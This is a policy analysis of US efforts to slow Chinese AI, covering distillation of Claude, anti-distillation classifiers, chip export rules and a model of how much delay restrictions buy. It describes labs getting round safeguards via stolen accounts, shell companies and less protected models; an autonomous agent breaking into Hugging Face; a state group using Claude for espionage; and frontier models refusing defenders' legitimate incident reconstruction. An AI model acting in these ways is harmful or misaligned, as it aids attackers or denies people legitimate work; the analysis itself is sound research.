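Most responses to the accusations have come from the Chinese government, not from the accused companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by then. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic also named SenseTime.

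China's commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American developers who had trained on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, AsiaOne reports.

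The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic and the American agencies agree. AsiaOne states that it is not illegal. But this does not answer the accusation that companies used stolen cards, false identities and other people's accounts. It is also not much of a double standard for an American company to train on a Chinese model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Breaking a provider's terms is a weaker charge than fraud, since a company can write almost anything into its terms. Anthropic blurs the difference between the two by calling every breach an "attack".

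### What the counts cannot show

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their models' ability came from copying. Ten times as many exchanges need not mean ten times as much benefit, because an exchange may be a short answer or hours of programming work. Many exchanges also served other purposes. Zhipu used most of its three million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot used Claude partly to serve its own customers. Laboratories also discard some of what they collect, and Anthropic's research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns involved.

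To measure the benefit of distillation, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without Claude's outputs and compare the results. Anthropic's programming test comes closest, but it compares training on full reasoning with training on summaries. Without the student model's score before either kind of training, the test does not show how much distillation added overall.

People with access to more information disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. The American agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

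Z.ai's case offers some evidence for both views. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.ai depended on the outputs of American models. But that same week it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times as large because of a new design.

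### Making the outputs harder to copy

In October Anthropic reported much better results against distillation. It restricts access to its newer models' reasoning more tightly and uses a two-stage classifier to flag attempts to extract it. It lowers usage limits for accounts with repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. According to 许, the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

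Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the data distillers harvest has fallen by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as referring to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted", so the figure leaves out ordinary answers and summaries, which still have value for training. It also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic does not know about. Still, when Uren predicted that the grey market would survive any restriction short of a ban, he did not consider that Anthropic can reduce what a copier learns from each request without closing the market.

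Copiers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic saw Zhipu try to copy Fable's hacking abilities, give up because of the safeguards, and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. It saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. This is good evidence for putting strict barriers around a few models, at least where the developer can do without ordinary customers. For models on general sale, one company's safeguards may mostly lead copiers to use a competitor's model.

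### Washington's response

In a memo of 23 April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. It promised to share information with American companies, help them develop good defences, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also doubted that the abilities of distilled models would hold up over time. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

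No penalties have followed. Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration had planned in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) reports that no company had been added to the list over distillation by 15 October. Listing DeepSeek might not stop it from using a hosted model, because BIS has generally not treated the use of hosted software as an export. Anthropic reminded lawmakers that Alibaba would be easier to pressure because its shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States.

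Zhou describes two proposals in Congress, neither of which had become law by mid-October:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, as well as models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation.

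Chinese developers would lose government customers under both, but neither would stop anyone from copying Claude. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

The crackdown reported in November combined those defences with BIS's new rule on chips in foreign data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as losing several methods they had long relied on. The two measures reinforce each other, since a laboratory needs chips to train on what it has copied. Neither measure is a sanction for copying, and the chip rule applies equally to Chinese companies that have never misused an American model.

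### Costs to legitimate users

Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but copying may also be rare. If one request in a thousand is a copying attempt and the classifier catches them all, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean that about half the blocked requests come from innocent users. Anthropic admits that some of these users pay for wrongly blocked requests. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier parts of a conversation.

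Identity checks add delays and require customers to hand over personal documents. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had used those programmes most. Many of the people the programmes were meant to help now face more checks. Anthropic also loses money. According to 许, it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and conceded that a provider has a financial incentive to do nothing.

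The evasion also harms users. Intermediaries steal accounts from paying customers. Xiaomi's copying exposed names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its users to Anthropic, in at least a dozen languages. Tighter checks may reduce these harms if they make the trade unprofitable, but they may also drive more Chinese users to resellers who record what they type.

These harms are harder to justify when a provider excludes China from every model rather than only the strongest ones. A Chinese-owned clothing shop in Paris cannot use Claude to answer its customers, and a professor in Wuhan has to break the terms of service to get its help with a lecture. A free Chinese model would usually do this work as well, so refusing them protects very little. A provider could sell them its weaker models and apply the ownership rule only to its frontier models. But resellers would probably exploit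 those accounts too, and Zhipu made the effort to copy from Opus 4.6 even though it was by then an old model.

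## Restricting chips and rented computing power

Restricting China's access to American models gains little time unless chips are also scarce there, because a laboratory with enough chips can build its own frontier model. The US government has tried to keep chips scarce in China since October 2022, but its policy in 2026 has been inconsistent. In January it became more willing to allow sales of some powerful chips to China, and in November it restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

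### Training a model and serving its users

A shortage of chips affects training a model and serving it to users differently. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one H200 completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,500 H200s.

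Running a model for a few people takes far fewer chips. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H200s. A government hacking team could run a stolen copy on a single server, which usually holds eight chips. Export controls will not keep eight chips out of a country the size of China.

Serving the public is much more demanding. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, so fast memory matters as much as fast arithmetic. Providers answer many users at once so that each read of the weights serves all of them, but they also have to keep each user's conversation in memory, and long conversations take up a lot of it. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in November that DeepSeek had begun to ration its free service to save computing power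 by cutting off long conversations, capping daily use and limiting the length of prompts. American companies ration free users too, so this is only weak evidence that the export controls are working.

Laboratories can use many of the same chips to train models and to run them for users, so a laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between its current users and its next model. Reinforcement learning involves both kinds of work, because the model must generate many attempts before training can reinforce the good ones. It would therefore be hard to design a control that slowed Chinese training without affecting Chinese AI services.

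### Selling H200s while restricting models

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence to send a chip like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips already on the commercial market, if the exporter meets certain conditions. A chip qualifies if its memory can move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H200's TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800.

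The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The AMD chip has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to include chips they were willing to let companies sell to China. The change was large, since the H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, and BIS had started requiring licences for the H20 only nine months earlier.

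This policy conflicts with strict limits on model access. In January 2025 BIS wanted to require licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A year later it was prepared to consider letting Chinese companies buy the chips to train such a model. By the calculation above, 32,500 H200s would train one in three months. In June the Commerce Department went further on models and required a licence before a British engineer could use Fable 5.

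BIS's stated reasons conflict as well. It justified the January policy as necessary to preserve American leadership in AI. In November it said it wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, which is why a laboratory would buy H200s.

One argument for the January policy is that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are considerably better, so selling the previous generation might keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers while leaving them a step behind. This is close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022. It works only if older chips are a poor substitute for new ones, but a laboratory can make up much of the difference by buying more of the older chips and paying for the electricity. Chinese buyers think American chips matter. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of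 supplying restricted chips "huge, really huge".

The policy changed little at first. When Nvidia reported its results on 25 February, it said the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for customers in China, but Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. The Chinese government was also discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying the chip.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Before November, American controls covered the sale of chips but generally not their rental. A Malaysian company could lawfully import Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory that was not allowed to buy them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their flagship models this way in South-East Asia.

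*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of any kind.) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

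The rule contains two new licence requirements, one based on who uses the chips and the other on where they go.

1. **Customers.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total.
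2. **Destinations.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS thinks these countries carry a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The first does not apply to recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. The second does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

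The table applies both requirements to some invented cases.

| Transaction | New licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 5,000 H200s to serve local banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company sends the same chips to its own data centre in Malaysia to serve those banks | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| The American company later rents all 5,000 to a Chinese laboratory | Yes, because of the customer |
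| A German company buys 5,000 H200s and rents 500 to a Chinese laboratory | No, because 500 are below the threshold |
| The German company rents all 5,000 to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No, because recommendation systems are exempt |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the licence requirement also applies in the third case, when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if its present owner had no part in the original export. A foreign company also cannot avoid the requirement by building American chips into its own servers. BIS normally ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but this rule makes no such exception.

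Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, or a few hundred of the newer Blackwell chips. At the rate assumed above, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore rules out frontier training in a single data centre but allows smaller projects, as a small yard should. The licence for the five countries is much broader. A supplier may now need American permission to sell advanced chips to a hospital group in São Paulo with no Chinese connections.

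The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. Factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

### Open questions about enforcement

BIS will decide applications for the new data-centre licence case by case, without a presumption of denial. It also uses case-by-case review for H200s bound for China itself. If BIS approves most of the data-centre applications, the rule will mainly add paperwork, but if it refuses nearly all of them, Chinese companies will lose most of their lawful foreign computing capacity.

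Existing contracts are harder to restrict because the chips are already in the data centres, so BIS has no shipment to stop. Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS can threaten to block their next shipment. That should worry a company that plans to expand and replace its chips every few years, but may not worry one that expects to close before it needs more chips.

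The 12 million TPP limit applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. This covers the obvious way to split up a large training run, since chips at different sites have to exchange data constantly while they train one model. Serving a finished model is easier to divide among sites. A Chinese company could put a copy of its model in each of 20 data centres with different owners and rent 700 H200s in each, for a total of 14,000. It is unclear whether software that distributes users' requests among those sites would make them "linked". Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

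The exemption for recommendation systems depends on the data centre's operator knowing what its customer is computing. Online shops and social networks need large numbers of chips to choose which products and videos to show, but Alibaba and ByteDance also develop language models, and much of the same hardware can train them. An operator that respects its customers' privacy can measure their electricity use and network traffic more easily than it can tell what the computing is for.

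BIS also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a chip buyer can hide behind a shell company, as Anthropic says MiniMax did to resell access to models. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, of diverting Nvidia chips. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status under American export law for countries that tolerate evasion. It has not committed to these penalties, perhaps because they are heavy ones to impose on a trading partner over a few data centres.

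A Chinese company that rents computing power inside the United States seems to fall outside the new licence, because the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of data-centre deals from before November "significant but contestable". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* argues that the earlier controls did not prohibit remote access. A provider that relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 would have a good defence if BIS tried to penalise it now.

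### Estimates of the gap in compute

Two estimates in Anthropic's paper on 2028 suggest that the United States has a very large advantage in computing power. The first is that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, based on a comparison of their product plans. The second, from a different study, is that the United States will have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions.

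The figures measure different things. The Huawei estimate compares what Nvidia and Huawei make in a year, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, other Chinese chipmakers, and everything installed in earlier years. It also leaves out American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. The 11-fold estimate compares what each country can use from any source, which helps explain why it is so much smaller than the ratio of 25 to 1 or 50 to 1 between the two companies. It also assumes a policy that Washington had not adopted when Anthropic published the paper in May. The November rule covers part of that policy, while H200 sales would work against it.

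Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's production tripled in 2027, Huawei could increase its own by half and still drop from 4 percent to 2. The comparison uses TPP, which measures peak arithmetic but ignores memory, the connections between chips and software quality. Anthropic says that Chinese factories cannot make fast memory in large quantities or obtain the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so a fuller comparison might look worse for Huawei. But China has plenty of cheap electricity, which lets a laboratory run more of its weaker chips.

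The largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country with one-eleventh of another's compute would reach a given size of run roughly 19 months later, if both devoted the same share of their chips to their largest model. But China could devote a larger share, because Beijing could concentrate the country's chips in one or two laboratories, while several American companies split the American total.

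### How Chinese laboratories have adapted

Chinese laboratories have mostly responded to the controls by finding other ways to use American chips, the crudest of which is smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Even at $50,000 a chip, that would be 50,000 chips, as many as DeepSeek reportedly owned in early 2025. The alleged scheme was larger than the $1 billion that Dario Amodei thought smugglers could hide. Investigators did find it, but presumably after many of the servers had arrived.

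Some banned chips are apparently for rent inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that American companies may not sell there. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, which would be useful for experiments but far too few to train a frontier model. Anthropic also cites reports from the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

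Distillation is another way to use less compute, and AsiaOne presents it as part of a Chinese effort to offset the chip controls. But Anthropic expects tighter controls to hinder distillation too, because a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to make good use of what it copies. The chip shortage also gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to get more out of each chip, but it leaves them less compute for the experiments they need to learn how to do so.

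Moonshot's plans give the clearest sign of what the November rule might do. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was looking for more Blackwell chips and that its next model would be significantly larger than Kimi K3. In November, a week after the rule took effect, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A successor to K3 would appear around January 2027 on the usual schedule, or in July or later with the longer gap.

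Moonshot may not lose all its access to American chips, because it can still rent computing power below the threshold and its suppliers can apply for licences. The sources may have wanted the rule to look damaging, perhaps to win help from Beijing. Still, a company that could easily switch to Huawei's chips would have little reason to expect a six-month delay. The report is good evidence that at least one leading laboratory depends on rented American hardware, and that it could still get the computing power it needed under earlier controls on chip sales.

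### Chip controls in Congress

BIS can loosen the November rule as easily as it loosened its H200 policy, which is one reason some legislators want chip controls written into law. The rule also relies on BIS's power over chip transfers, and a court might decide that nothing is transferred when a data centre accepts a new customer. The Remote Access Security Act would settle that point by giving BIS explicit power over remote use.

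In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes legislators as waiting for the president's support. Trump's administration had opened the way to H200 sales, so a law blocking them would require him to reverse his policy or Congress to override him.

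## How much delay a restriction buys

A restriction delays a rival only until the rival has a good enough substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this delay mathematically. The paper addresses when a developer should publish a model's weights, but the same math applies to keeping a model from China.

### Adding up the routes to a substitute

In Commey's model, the wait ends when the rival can use a substitute that is adequate for its purpose. An AI model that finds software flaws is adequate for an agency that only wants a list of flaws, but may be little help to one that wants to automate a whole intrusion. The wait can also continue after the rival downloads a model, because running it can require many chips. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

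The rival may develop a substitute, steal one, copy a hosted model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or pick up a model that another developer releases. Each route has a yearly rate. A rate of 0.5 means that the rival has about a 0.14 percent chance of succeeding on any given day, which works out at an average wait of two years. If the routes are independent, the rival gets its substitute from whichever succeeds first, and the rates add:

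- total rate λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …
- expected wait = 1/λ

In Commey's baseline, capable adversaries such as state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors have a total rate of 0.95 per year, so they wait about 1.05 years. Defenders, the many people and organisations that protect software and networks, have a rate of 0.70 per year and wait about 1.43 years. Commey chose both rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

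The actual delay can differ widely from the average. The chance that a rival still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If λ is 0.95 per year, a capable adversary has a 38 percent chance of getting a substitute within six months and a 15 percent chance of still waiting after two years. A government that planned on a one-year lead would often get less.

### Who waits longest

Commey's main result concerns the balance between attackers and defenders. He adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability while the restriction lasts, counting later years for less:

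discounted access time = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate. The expression rises with λ, so a restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders about 1.90.

Model refusals can also hinder defenders in practice. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to reconstruct the attack with frontier models from commercial providers, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the reconstruction on their own machines with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Commey acknowledges that one incident cannot show how often providers turn defenders away.

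Restricting a model may still be better than releasing it. Release also helps petty criminals and other opportunists who had no other way to get it, and nobody can recall the copies. In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, yet controlled access beats publishing the weights with minimal restrictions. The best of his four policies is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards later. Publishing it with safeguards immediately is a close second.

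The ranking is sensitive to its inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and controlled access came first in 18 percent of them. Across narrower and wider input ranges, that share varied from 8 to 32 percent.

For policy on China, the result is mainly an argument against restrictions that also shut out friendly countries. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, cut off British defenders along with everyone in China. A rule that excludes only Chinese laboratories does not delay a German bank's access.

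### A worked example

This example uses invented rates to split Commey's 0.95 among four routes open to a Chinese laboratory: 0.45 for its own development, 0.30 for copying outputs, 0.15 for rivals' releases and 0.05 for theft.

| Restriction | Remaining rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.05 years |
| End theft | 0.90 | 1.11 years |
| Halve own development | 0.725 | 1.38 years |
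| End copying | 0.65 | 1.54 years |
| End copying and halve own development | 0.425 | 2.35 years |

Ending copying adds almost six months to the delay. Halving the rate of China's own development, perhaps by cutting off chips, adds about four. Doing both adds almost sixteen months, much more than the two gains combined, because each restriction has a larger effect when fewer other routes are open. Ending theft adds only three weeks by itself but would add almost four months if the other two restrictions were already in place.

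Officials therefore have reason to combine restrictions and to judge them together. A crackdown on distillation might achieve little while laboratories can rent plenty of chips, but a lot once they cannot. Even with both restrictions in place, the laboratory in the example has a 19 percent chance of finding a substitute within six months.

Extra delay also has to be put to use. Suppose selected defenders get a model early, as Anthropic's partners did under Project Glasswing, and need time to repair the flaws it finds. If they finish at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance that they finish in time, before adversaries find a substitute, as:

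μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

He assumes that repairs take about five months on average (μ = 2.5). With a head start of one year, the defenders finish in time in 70 percent of cases. Ending copying raises that to 76 percent, and also halving China's own development raises it to 81 percent. Doubling the speed of repairs without any new restrictions raises it from 70 to 84 percent. On these numbers, helping hospitals and software maintainers install patches twice as fast would protect them more than both restrictions on China combined.

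### When the routes affect one another

Commey assumes that closing one route leaves the others unchanged. That is unrealistic for copying, because laboratories also use copied answers to speed up their own research. If ending copying also cut the rate of laboratories' own development in the example from 0.45 to 0.30, the total rate would fall to 0.50, and the wait would be two years instead of 1.54.

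The laboratory might also respond by moving engineers and chips from copying to research. If that raised the rate of its own development to 0.60, the total would be 0.80 and the wait only 1.25 years. Depending on which effect was stronger, ending copying could delay the laboratory by anywhere from two to eleven months.

A laboratory may download weights released by a competitor that trained on Claude's answers, so ending that copying would slow this route too. A single release can also end the wait for many organisations on the same day, as DeepSeek's R1 did for some in January 2025. Commey's model leaves out such common shocks.

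In the model, a laboratory that has worked on a problem for two years is also no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Real laboratories learn as they go, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a constant rate probably exaggerates both the chance of success in the first few weeks and the chance of a very long wait. I trust the example's 2.35-year figure less than its 1.05-year figure.

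The example also leaves out access through middlemen, which matters to a rival that only wants to use a model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations. Without having to wait for a Chinese substitute, the group used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

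### What six months is worth

The value of a delay depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured this for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They rate each task, mostly in software, by how long it takes a skilled person, and find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, so the growth over a delay of m months is:

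2^(m/3.6)

For six months, this comes to a factor of about 3.2. The best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a rival six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. The sixteen months gained by both restrictions in the worked example would amount to a factor of about 20, if the trend lasted that long.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change would put the six-month growth factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The task lengths are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

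A factor of 3.2 on METR's tasks may not translate into the same factor at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. If American and Chinese models fell short of the projections by the same proportion, the ratio between them would not change. But Naam also found that task lengths inside OpenAI had grown much more slowly than projected, and at that slower rate six months would amount to less than a factor of 3.2.

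The factor matters most to a government that wants a general lead. It matters less to a hospital waiting for a software patch, which needs a certain number of months no matter how much the best models improve.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* provides some evidence on actual delays. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model.

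ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. But in none of the 41 tasks did K3 achieve full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

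The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole intrusion in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

A success rate of one in ten understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give K3 a 65 percent chance of at least one complete intrusion. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately included for the attacker to find.

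The testers also ran only a few tests on K3 and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get a more restricted version, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore overstate the practical difference between K3 and an American model for an attacker without special access.

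Moonshot AI's next model, K3.1 Pro, may have closed part of the gap. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October, reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's own hacking test, in which the model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to achieve full code execution. It succeeded in 81.0 percent of the tasks within three attempts.

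Moonshot's test gives the model a hint and the source code, so its score isn't directly comparable with ExploitBench results. Still, the score suggests that a Chinese laboratory had a model capable of full code execution by late October, about six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The 81 percent also understates what Moonshot can do. The company removed security-related material from the public version's training data, and a version trained with that material scored 90.5 percent. Tests of published models can therefore miss a stronger model that a laboratory keeps for itself. The same is true of American companies. OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model it had never released.

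### Estimates of the gap in months

Most estimates of China's lag count the months between the release of a Chinese model and the release of an American model that performed about as well. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on a broader set of benchmarks.

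Other figures are less direct. The Chinese news site Huxiu published a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* uses a new index of AI progress but does not identify the American model. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the only forecast, which considers the combined effect of export controls and the distillation crackdown.

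| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Huxiu | Chinese AI in general | 3 to 12 months |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model | 93 days |
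| Ahmed | Chinese models in future | Up to 9 months |

How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro appears depends heavily on the test. UK AISI found it five months behind on separate hacking tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than an American model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. A model can apparently catch up on short tasks well before it can carry out a long operation.

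The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. If American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in August, the gap is seven months measured from the weaker American model and three months from the stronger one. A line drawn through the American scores gives a gap of about five months. scaling01 prefers the line but concedes that it hides sudden jumps.

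Sudden jumps in capability are a serious problem for these estimates. UK AISI had earlier found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. But GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that the institute had seen. The institute warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same advances.

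A gap between release dates also differs from the wait in Commey's model. Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to wait for a Chinese release, and someone without enough chips has to wait longer. Turning a six-month gap into a rate of two a year and putting it into his formula would be a mistake.

### How much of the gap comes from restriction

The delay caused by the restrictions is the current gap between Chinese and frontier models minus the gap that would have existed without the restrictions. Only the current gap is observable. If Chinese models are six months behind, the restrictions might account for five of those months or for none.

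The history of the gap between American and Chinese models does not settle how much delay a restriction buys. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, measures the gap with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, while the US government was tightening its chip controls. The lead had grown to about 9 points by November 2025, and a later comparison put Fable 5 five points ahead of Kimi K3.

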